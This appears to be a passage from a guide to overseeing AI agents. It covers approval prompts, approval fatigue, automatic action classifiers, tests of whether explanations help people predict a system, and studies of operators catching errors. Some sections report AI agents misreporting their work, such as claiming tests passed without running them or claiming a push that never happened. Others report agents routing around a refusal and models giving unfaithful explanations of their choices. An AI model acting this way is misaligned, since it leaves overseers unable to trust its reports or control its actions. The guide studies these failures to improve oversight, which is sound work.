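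### Levels of approval in agent products

An approval request is an alert that also stops the work until someone answers. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's report on AI agents describes several versions used in agent products. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a simple confirmation or hand control back so that a person can change the details. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the person approve, edit or reject each action.

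For the refund agent, these levels might look like this:

| Level | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Run without asking | Read an order record |
| Approve, edit or reject | Pay more than €294, with the amount open to correction |
| Work only while the operator watches | Use a courier's website for the first time |
| Refuse | Delete a customer's account |

Editing is useful because a plain rejection may not stop the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents usually look for another route after a refusal. That helps if the operator objected only to using one database, but not if they objected to the whole idea. The study also suggests that tool vendors show in the permission prompt whether an action is recoverable.

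Supervised mode is demanding. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, had people watch an agent use websites with manipulative designs, such as boxes ticked in advance. Supervised agents avoided more of these designs than unsupervised ones, though some still worked. The supervisors' attention narrowed and their mental workload rose. The refund shop could use this mode for a few minutes at a time, but hardly for a whole shift.

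### Approval fatigue

People who receive many requests tend to stop examining them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published earlier that year, put the figure at 93%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they don't approve every kind of request as readily.

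An experiment by Anthropic gives stronger evidence. During a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) rejected it. An automatic check by a separate AI model that reviews each action blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that the check missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943.

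Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were working on a test project, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose own files are at risk, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in an agent that interrupts people less. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% is too low for these prompts to be a dependable safeguard.

Many users turn off approval prompts altogether. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. A request to run "setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it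 runs whatever code the file contains.

Even a clear prompt can lack the information the operator needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that this information may not be in the action itself. The refund agent might ask to read a customer's bank details and, ten minutes later, to send a file to a courier. Each request looks reasonable, but together they could leak the bank details.

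In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the damage goes beyond tiredness. They extend Bainbridge's point about lost practice to AI agents, and add that developers may worsen the damage by training agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, the agents will learn to produce more of them.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent's user has to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. Much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation and from users' own reports, and they present the training loop as a possibility they haven't observed. The fall in catch rates within a session supports the claim about fatigue but doesn't show a lasting loss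 of skill.

### Ask only about irreversible or uncertain actions

The most direct remedy is to ask for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 requests and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each one, down to a minimum of 20%. By the 45th request, this reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions. On a set of 125 difficult actions, safety was best when the software sent 64% of them to the reviewer. At that rate, 42% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 57% when it sent everything.

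Turan assumed the shape of this decline rather than measuring it in people. Anthropic's testers performed far worse than the modelled reviewer even at the start of a session, so the model's numbers can't be used to set a real threshold. The model does show how an attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one harmful request among many harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time against software that requested approval for 88% of routine actions, and never against software that requested it for 26%.

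Claude Code's auto mode, for example, reduces the number of approval requests. It can read files and edit those inside the project without approval, where version control makes changes easy to review. An automatic check examines riskier actions and prompts the user if it blocks three in a row or 20 in a session.

This remedy depends on the software that sorts the actions. In tests that Anthropic published in March 2026, a fast first filter wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second stage reduced the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. The test included only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends human review for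 high-stakes changes to live systems.

Sending low-confidence cases to a person helps only if the software has low confidence in the cases it gets wrong. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a classifier that sorts an agent's tools by their consequences, such as spending money. When a rule blocked a category, the classifier let through 14% of the tools in that category. Asking the user about low-confidence cases reduced this only to 11%, because most of the mistakes were high-confidence.

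Letting operators write the rules themselves worked less well than two alternatives in Yan's experiment with 113 people who don't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who were asked to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of these seven, and people with an automatic reviewer blocked 53.9%. People who first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories blocked about 40%.

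They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 but did not reliably reduce total time. These participants still felt about as much in control as the others. It isn't clear why they approved more, and Yan assigned some late recruits only to this group, so assignment was not fully random. Still, the results show that fewer prompts don't guarantee more careful answers.

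### Review work in batches

In batch review, the agent finishes a unit of work and the operator checks all of it at once. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because related actions are easier to judge side by side. The bank details and the courier's file from the earlier example would appear on the same screen.

Batch review delays correction, so an early mistake can spread through the later steps. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared a single check at the end of a task with checkpoints during it, placed according to how often the agent made errors. The checkpoints saved a lot of time when the error came early and took slightly longer when it came late, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. Actions that nobody can undo need a decision before they run, so batch review doesn't suit them either. And if a batch is too large, the operator may skim it as they would a stream of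 prompts.

### Widen autonomy as the agent earns it

The Singapore AI Safety Institute recommends graduated autonomy, in which an agent starts with limited freedom and needs fewer approvals as it builds up a good record. The refund agent might at first need approval for every payment above €50, and the shop might raise the limit to €100 after 300 payments without a detected error.

A record with no detected errors may come from an inattentive reviewer. *Let the Agent Do It?* found that repeated approval can reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust. Suppose 2% of these payments are wrong. A reviewer who catches every error has about a 0.2% chance of finding none in 300 payments. For a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, the chance is 44%.

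The shop should therefore base the decision on a separate audit rather than on the operator's approvals. The record should also cover the same kind of action, since 300 correct payments of €70 are little evidence about payments of €700. After an update to the agent, the shop should restore the earlier limit until it has tested the new version.

### Signs of a wrong threshold

Several signs suggest that the operator is getting too many alerts or requests:

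- Alerts are still unopened at the end of the day, or the operator opens them too late to act.
- Review time falls while the approval rate stays the same, or does not rise for more complicated work. Mitchell and colleagues list both as signs of fading attention.
- Operators create blanket permissions or switch the prompts off.
- The operator acts on far fewer alerts than the arithmetic predicts. With the stricter refund alert, that should be about 20% of them. If it falls to 3%, either the alert has got worse or the operator has stopped looking.

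Too few alerts are harder to notice than too many, because nobody sees what the software let through. With the strict refund alert, the operator has time for about 18 more checks a day and can use them on payments the alert did not flag. The operator can expect to find a wrong payment among these about once a week. If the operator finds one every day, the threshold is too high or the agent has begun to make a new kind of error.

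Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring review times and approval rates is also a form of workplace surveillance. Operators can game the figures, too. If the shop sets a minimum review time, a busy operator can leave each claim open for a minute without reading it. Operators are less likely to game the figures if the shop uses them to adjust the threshold and the workload, and keeps them out of performance reviews.

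## Test whether the explanation lets people predict the system

When the refund operator opens a flagged payment, the screen shows the agent's reason for approving it, such as "Courier's record confirms second parcel". An operator who reads enough of these reasons should get better at predicting how the agent will handle other claims. The builder can check this by measuring simulatability (how well a person can predict a system's output) with and without the explanation.

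### How the test works

At the refund shop, a simple version has four steps:

1. The builder takes two batches of past claims, one for learning and one for testing, and looks up the agent's decision on each claim.
2. Two groups of people study the learning batch. Both groups see the claims and the decisions, but only one group sees the agent's reasons.
3. Both groups then see the test batch without decisions or reasons, and predict whether the agent paid or refused each claim.
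4. The builder subtracts the accuracy of the group that saw no reasons from the accuracy of the group that did.

Suppose each group has ten people who each predict 40 decisions. The group without reasons gets 240 of its 400 predictions right (60%), and the group with reasons gets 288 right (72%). The gain is 12 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 19. The true interval is wider, because answers from the same person or about the same claim tend to be similar. With only one person in each group, the interval would be about 20 points either way, too wide to show whether the reasons helped.

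Researchers report such results in several ways. The plain difference, 12 points, is the simulatability gain. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, divide one accuracy by the other and call the result utility, which here is 72/60, or 1.2. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

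normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

This gives 0.12/0.40, or 30%, so the reasons removed 30% of the wrong predictions. The normalised figure is fairer when people already predict well, but it is also less stable. A few lucky guesses could raise accuracy from 96% to 97%, which gives a normalised figure of 25%.

These steps test forward simulation, in which people predict the output for a given input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes this from counterfactual simulation, in which people see an input, its output and the explanation, and then predict the output for a changed input. For example, the operator sees that the agent paid €140 because of the courier's record, and predicts whether it would still pay without that record. The builder then runs the agent on the changed claim to check the prediction.

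Forward simulation is closer to how operators work through a queue, while counterfactual simulation shows more directly whether a particular reason is informative. Neither test shows whether operators will catch more errors, because people can get better at predicting a system without getting better at noticing when it is wrong.

### Stop the explanation from giving away the answer

If a reason begins "Approved because", anyone who reads it can predict the decision without learning anything about the agent. Some technical explanations give away the answer by including the model's predicted probability. Several early studies had this problem because they explained the same cases that people had to predict. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, combined four safeguards:

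- They explained different cases from the ones people had to predict.
- They measured how well people predicted after seeing the same examples without explanations.
- They included equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong.
- They required a prediction for every case. If people can skip cases, an explanation that applies to only a few of them can get a perfect score.

The balance of right and wrong cases matters especially for the refund agent, which settles 98% of claims correctly. Someone who knows the refund rules could predict 98% of its decisions without knowing anything about the agent. To make knowing the rules insufficient, the builder can test people on 40 claims where the shop owed nothing, of which the agent paid 20 and refused 20. Someone who always predicts the correct decision then scores 50%, as does someone who always predicts a payment. The drawback is that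 people's prediction accuracy on this batch differs from their accuracy on a normal day's claims.

In a counterfactual test, people can do well by repeating the model's original answer if the changes to the input rarely affect it. Hase and Bansal therefore chose changes that had a 50% chance of leaving the answer the same.

For explanations that have to appear beside the case they explain, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020, *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*) developed a score that controls for whether the explanation reveals the output. They also trained models to write explanations that help an observer predict the output, with a penalty for giving it away.

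An explanation might also improve people's predictions just by making them pay more attention. Colin and colleagues checked for this by giving one group explanations that had nothing to do with the model. The refund shop could do the same by showing a third group reasons from other claims.

### Results for older explanation methods

Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on 32 undergraduates, who gave 2,166 responses about two models. One model judged whether film reviews were positive, and the other whether a person earned more than $50,000. The students studied 16 examples, predicted the model's output on new cases, studied the examples again with explanations, and predicted the same new cases again. In the counterfactual version, they predicted how changes to a case would affect the model's output, first without and then with an explanation of the original output.

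Before they saw explanations, students correctly predicted the model's output about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on incomes. LIME, which lists the features that pushed the model towards its answer, raised accuracy on incomes by 11 points. Explanations that showed a similar known case raised accuracy on counterfactual questions by 9.5 points. These were the only two significant results among 20 comparisons, and about one would reach significance by chance if no explanation helped. Combining four methods in one explanation didn't significantly improve accuracy, although students rated the combination among the best.

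A useful reason has to indicate what the system would do if the factor it cites were absent. The model had rated the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and one method explained this with the word "bittersweet". Students then had to predict the rating after several words had changed, including "bittersweet" to "teary". The explanation covered only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it didn't help them. "Courier's record confirms second parcel" has the same gap, because the operator cannot tell whether the agent would refuse to pay without the record or pay for another reason.

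Colin and colleagues pointed out that students in this experiment always saw the cases without explanations first, so practice could have affected the results. In their own study, with 1,150 people online, each person saw only one kind of explanation. The explanations were heatmaps marking the parts of an image that mattered most to the model. In each of three rounds, people studied five images and then predicted the model's answers for seven new images without heatmaps.

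SmoothGrad was the only one of the six heatmap methods that helped significantly in two of the three tasks. Averaged over the three rounds, its results were:

| Task | Accuracy without heatmaps | Accuracy after SmoothGrad | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves, where the model relied on the background | 61.6% | 74.0% | 1.20 |
| Two families of leaves that are hard to tell apart | 75.2% | 85.0% | 1.13 |
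| Two kinds of fox that the model often confused | 59.9% | 55.6% | 0.93 |

No method significantly improved predictions about the foxes. Colin and colleagues had chosen this task to test whether heatmaps help people understand a model's failures, and it is the closest of the three tasks to an operator's job. They suggest that a heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the model, but not which features of that part mattered. If the map highlights a fox's ear, the viewer still doesn't know whether the model responded to the ear's shape, size or colour.

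Tests with game-playing agents also had mixed results. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people predicted a Pac-Man agent's behaviour equally well from heatmap-like displays and from plain screenshots. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) asked people to predict an agent's next move at a series of decision points. Some saw heatmaps, some saw bars breaking down the rewards the agent expected from each move, and some saw both.

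The displays drew attention to different things. All eight people who noticed a subtle flaw caused by the agent's training method had seen the reward bars. Of the 15 who commented on how the agent behaved when it expected to die, ten had seen heatmaps. If about half of the participants saw each display, a split of ten to five could easily happen by chance, but eight to none would be unlikely. A builder should ask people what they noticed as well as what they predicted.

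### Precision and generality

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which people can apply to many other cases. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can use these explanations to predict a model's other answers correctly. When asked whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered yes and explained that people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to give the same answer about pork belly, but it answered no.

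Chen and colleagues measure precision and generality. Precision is the share of changed questions on which the reader's prediction matches the model's answer, counting only questions where the explanation implies an answer. Generality is the variety of those questions, calculated as 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of them.

Suppose the refund agent explains, "I pay when the courier's record shows every parcel." The builder writes ten variations of the claim, two of which concern damaged goods, which the explanation doesn't cover. The reader predicts the agent's decision correctly on six of the other eight, so precision is 75%. If the average similarity between pairs of these eight claims is 0.3, generality is 0.7. An explanation that covered only one courier on one day might have perfect precision but very low generality, and would hardly help the reader predict the decision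 on the next claim.

Explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on yes/no questions. Explanations that the models wrote before answering were no more precise than ones they wrote afterwards, and general explanations were neither more nor less precise than narrow ones. Chen and colleagues did not measure how well people predicted without explanations, so the 80% doesn't show how much the explanations helped.

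They also asked people to judge how factually correct and coherent each explanation was. These judgements had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.02). Hase and Bansal likewise found no evidence that people predicted better after explanations they had rated highly. The refund shop therefore can't replace the prediction test with a survey of which reasons operators like.

Predictions of open-ended output are harder to score, because two messages to a customer can differ in wording and mean the same thing. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extends precision to this kind of output by checking whether the model's output is among those the reader considered possible. A reader who considers almost anything possible will nearly always be right, so the builder also has to check how much the explanation narrowed the possibilities.

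### Current results for language models

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) reports on 28 people who predicted GPT-4's answers to changed yes/no questions. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, or about 14 more correct answers out of 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The same people answered first without explanations and then with them, so seeing the questions a second time may account for some of this rise.

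Participants' comments suggest why accuracy rose so little. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question, but not when the question changed a condition they hadn't mentioned. Some also included plausible details that persuaded participants but didn't determine the model's answer. For example, after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, one person concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

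Language models that made the same kind of predictions benefited far more from the explanations. The weaker of two models gained about 30 points and the stronger about 15.

Mayne and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They had 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer yes/no questions about short descriptions of people, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Five other language models then predicted the original models' answers for similar people who differed in at most two features. Explanations from all 18 models improved these predictions, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 37% of the largest possible gain.

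However, about 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve.

Results also varied by subject. The average normalised gain was 43% for questions about diabetes but 6% for moral dilemmas. Builders can use the same method to find which facts a system explains badly. In income predictions, for instance, explanations were misleading more often when the new person had a different education or occupation, but not when the person differed in race, sex or age.

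Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026) that explanations did not help unless the researchers first trained models to write them. The researchers looked for unexpected behaviour in language models' responses and ran experiments to find the cause. In one case, a model misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers changed the names of the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30.

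They then asked five other models, from weak to strong, to predict whether such changes to a prompt would alter the behaviour. Explanations from the untrained models did not improve the predictions. After the models were trained on thousands of such experiments, their explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate. The trained models had learned to give confident, specific explanations that were often wrong.

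Three tools that read a model's internal activity also failed to improve predictions, though all three had been useful for finding behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into models. The tools' output usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never linked the two.

These studies tested different cases on different readers, which probably explains most of the disagreement. Mayne and colleagues used short descriptions with a few features and two possible answers, so an explanation of which features mattered could apply to many similar people. Karvonen and colleagues studied mistakes and oddities in long conversations with many possible causes, where an explanation that is nearly right may be useless. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this difference themselves.

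An explanation also helps less when the reader can already predict the system well, and it can do more harm by replacing a good guess with a bad one. This fits the smaller gain for Hong and Roth's stronger model and the losses for Karvonen and colleagues' strongest predictors. An experienced refund operator may resemble a strong predictor more than a weak one, though nobody has tested this.

Builders should therefore report results for routine cases and errors separately. Suppose operators predict the agent's decisions on 100 routine claims and 20 claims that it wrongly pays. With explanations, their accuracy rises from 80% to 88% on the routine claims but falls from 50% to 40% on the wrongly paid ones. Overall accuracy rises from 75% to 80%, so a single score would hide the drop on the wrongly paid claims, which matter most.

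Builders also have to allow for systems that give different answers to the same question. If the refund agent pays a certain claim in seven runs out of ten, even the best prediction will be right only 70% of the time. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of self-explanations should account for this variation and not treat a single run as conclusive. Mayne and colleagues ran one model repeatedly and calculated that randomness limited the normalised gain to 78%. The measured gain was 36%, so randomness accounted for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

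### Whether a model can stand in for the operator

If the refund shop struggles to find 20 people to make predictions for an afternoon, it might use a language model instead, which can make thousands overnight. Some evidence supports this substitution. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. But these people had passed an exam on the task, and they were judging what an explanation logically implied, which is a narrower job than guessing what a system will do.

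In Hong and Roth's study, the model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, when coin flips would match about half the time. Explanations produced gains of at least 15 points for the models but only two for people. The comparison is rough because the models judged a larger set of questions, but a builder who tested only on models could badly overestimate how much an explanation helps operators.

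The choice of model can determine whether an explanation appears to help or harm, as it did for Karvonen and colleagues. A model also reads every word of a reason equally closely, unlike an operator who still has 20 payments to check at 17:55.

Models may be better at ranking explanation designs than at predicting how much each one helps. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained simple algorithms to use explanations and compared their results with people's, including those of Hase and Bansal's students. The algorithms did relatively well with explanations that helped people and relatively badly with ones that didn't.

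The refund shop could use several models of different strengths to discard the worst designs and find misleading reasons, then test the remaining designs on people. It should also give a small batch of claims to both the models and the people and compare how much the explanations help each group, because two groups can agree on most answers and still benefit differently from the explanations.

### Faithfulness

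A plausible explanation sounds right to a person, but it is faithful only if it matches how the system reached its decision. Karvonen and colleagues asked a model to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was first on the list, the model always picked it and attributed the choice to the show's popularity in its written reasoning. When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model picked it in only four of 30 responses.

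*From Plausible to Actionable* lists several reasons to doubt the explanations models give of themselves, including their tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It also notes that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers less accurate, so the refund shop should test the agent with the same instructions it uses in normal operation.

A prediction test provides evidence of faithfulness but can't prove it. Suppose the refund agent really favours long-standing customers but attributes its refunds to clear photographs. If long-standing customers usually send clear photographs, the explanation will help operators predict its decisions, but it will fail when a new customer sends one. A perfectly faithful explanation can also be useless. Nobody could predict a refund from a complete list of the numbers inside a model.

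Mayne and colleagues tested whether models have information about themselves that others lack. They replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell by only two to four percentage points, from 30–36% to 28–33%. The drop suggests that models have some information of this kind, but an unrelated model's explanations could provide most of the benefit. In a different test, Karvonen and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did no better than other models trained on the same data.

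The most direct check is to change the supposed cause and run the system again. If the refund agent attributes a payment to the courier's record, the builder can delete the record from a copy of the claim and run the agent 30 times on each version. If the agent pays in 28 runs with the record and 27 without it, the record was not decisive. If it pays in only three runs without the record, the explanation was probably correct. Karvonen and colleagues spent about $1 to $2 on each of their investigations, so the shop could check a sample every week. An operator could also run this check on an important claim that can wait a few minutes.

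### Agents' reports compared with their actions

An agent that works for an hour may take dozens of actions, and the operator often sees only its final report. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, September 2026) compared three records from a collection of 5,851 real coding sessions: the agent's stated plan, its final report, and the automatically recorded log of its actions.

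The average report mentioned only 9.4% of the agent's actions. This is partly unavoidable, because a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. A report that mentioned everything would be as long as the log. But these omissions limit what a reader can learn. A language model given only the report and asked to reconstruct the types of action in the log scored 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match.

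Agents also abandoned an average of 28% of the steps in their plans. Developers were no more likely to correct the code later when an agent had departed further from its plan, so these departures were not in themselves a sign of bad work. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the log, which is a problem for oversight.

The researchers measured this by comparing the order of steps in the plan, the log and the report. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, change it and run the tests. It reads the file, changes it twice and stops, but reports that it read the file, changed it and ran the tests. All three reported steps appear in the plan in the right order, but only two appear in the log. The difference is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33, and a positive difference means that the report is closer to the plan than to the log. The median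 difference across all sessions was zero, so reports were not generally closer to the plan. But the difference tended to be larger when the agent's actions were further from its plan (a rank correlation of 0.55).

Some individual reports were unreliable. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any tests. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to a shared server, but the log contained no push. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not conclude that the agents meant to mislead. They studied only coding agents, most of them running in the same program. Developers have also reported that agents gave false accounts of their actions.

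An operator needs records that the agent did not write and cannot change. For the refund agent, these include the log of its database searches, the bank's list of payments and the warehouse's own entries. The screen should link each claim in a report to the record that supports it. "Approved €140" could link to the payment queue, and "Checked both parcel numbers" to the two searches. Claims about results need particular care, because the evidence often comes from a separate action. If the agent reports that a customer has received the money, the screen should mark the claim as unconfirmed until the bank confirms it.

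## Test whether operators catch more errors

An operator who can predict the refund agent's decisions may still let its mistakes through. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the same problem in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a pricing model.

In the first experiment, everyone who had a model saw the same 12 flats and the same predictions. The only differences were whether the model used two features or eight, and whether people saw its formula or just its output. The two-feature formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

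People who saw this short formula were the best at predicting the model's estimates. But on ordinary flats, they followed those estimates no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's output, even though the model was more accurate than they were. The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high. People who could see a formula stayed closer to this price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and typical US prices, gave the same results.

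In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates for all 12 flats before they knew there would be a model. This time, seeing the formula did not make them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the odd layout in the earlier experiments. They tested this with 800 more people, and warned half of them when a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the warning corrected the model more, and seeing the formula no longer made them significantly worse at it. For the refund operator, a line such as "This order came back in two parcels" may therefore help more than a description of how the agent weighs its evidence.

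These results come from testing members of the public on a few unusual flats. A professional who has used the same formula for a year might find it less distracting.

### Clinicians with a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues ran a similar test with professionals. They gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

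Each clinician saw two cases without AI and six with it. Three of the six came with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations based on the chest X-rays. Without AI, clinicians were 73.0% accurate. Their accuracy then changed as follows:

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy |
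|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the explanations improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have helped a little or done slight harm. Even the top of this range is well short of 11.3 points, so the explanations did not make up for the 11.3-point loss.

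According to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations often showed that the biased model was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This didn't help, possibly because a clinician who notices the irrelevant feature still has to work out the right diagnosis.

A smaller experiment also found little benefit from explanations. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. Adding the heatmap did not improve accuracy significantly.

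### What the meta-analyses add

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to these results, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers give them less attention.

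The relative skill of people and the AI mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Cabrera and colleagues' experiments on descriptions of an AI's behaviour include an example of each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, people were 55% accurate and the two together reached 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was 73% accurate, people were 81% accurate and the two together reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

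An organisation may still need an overseer when the AI is better on average, because the law requires one or because a few errors would be very harmful. The operator should then check the cases where they have an advantage, such as access to a record the AI didn't use.

A newer analysis is more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). This time, though, people gained more from AI that gave explanations (p = 0.002).

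This is weak evidence that the explanations caused the gain. Experiments with explanations may also have used different tasks or better models. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory, and they tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests. The gain is also relative to people without any AI, so it doesn't show what an explanation adds to a bare answer. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier meta-analysis that compared explanations with bare answers and found no additional benefit from explanations.

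None of these averages separates caught errors from accepted good advice.

### More agreement can look like better oversight

Mishra and colleagues' own experiment shows why the two should be counted separately. In it, 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from each source. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two sources agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust the advice more.

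Participants followed the advice more when they saw that the sources agreed, whether the advice was right or wrong. Seeing a disagreement didn't change their decisions. Written explanations raised accuracy, but again by making people follow the AI more in general.

Accuracy can rise this way even while people catch fewer errors. Suppose an AI gives advice on 200 yes/no questions and is right on 150 of them. People who follow 80% of its advice, good and bad alike, accept 120 right answers and reject 10 wrong ones, so they get 130 questions right. If an explanation leads them to follow 90%, they get 135 + 5 = 140 right. Their accuracy rises from 65% to 70%, but they catch only five of the AI's 50 errors instead of ten. The uncrewed-vehicle experiments had a milder version of this problem, since fuller displays mostly helped people accept good advice.

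Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate conclusions only when they conflict, and telling people what a conflict means for the AI's reliability. They have not tested these changes.

### Checking the finished work of an AI agent

An agent's trace may contain dozens of steps, whereas a price or a diagnosis is a single answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Microsoft's Magentic-UI prototype. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

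In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and checked its work with the ordinary trace. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent did not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Participants found the trace wordy and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer.

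The second study tried three hand-made summaries. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that linked to screenshots, and 65% with a specification. The specification listed what a correct answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed, for example that the family wanted no guest passes. Each design came with different tasks, which may explain some of these differences. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

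For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the trace, with links from each requirement to the evidence. Each participant judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface, and half of the answers were wrong:

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
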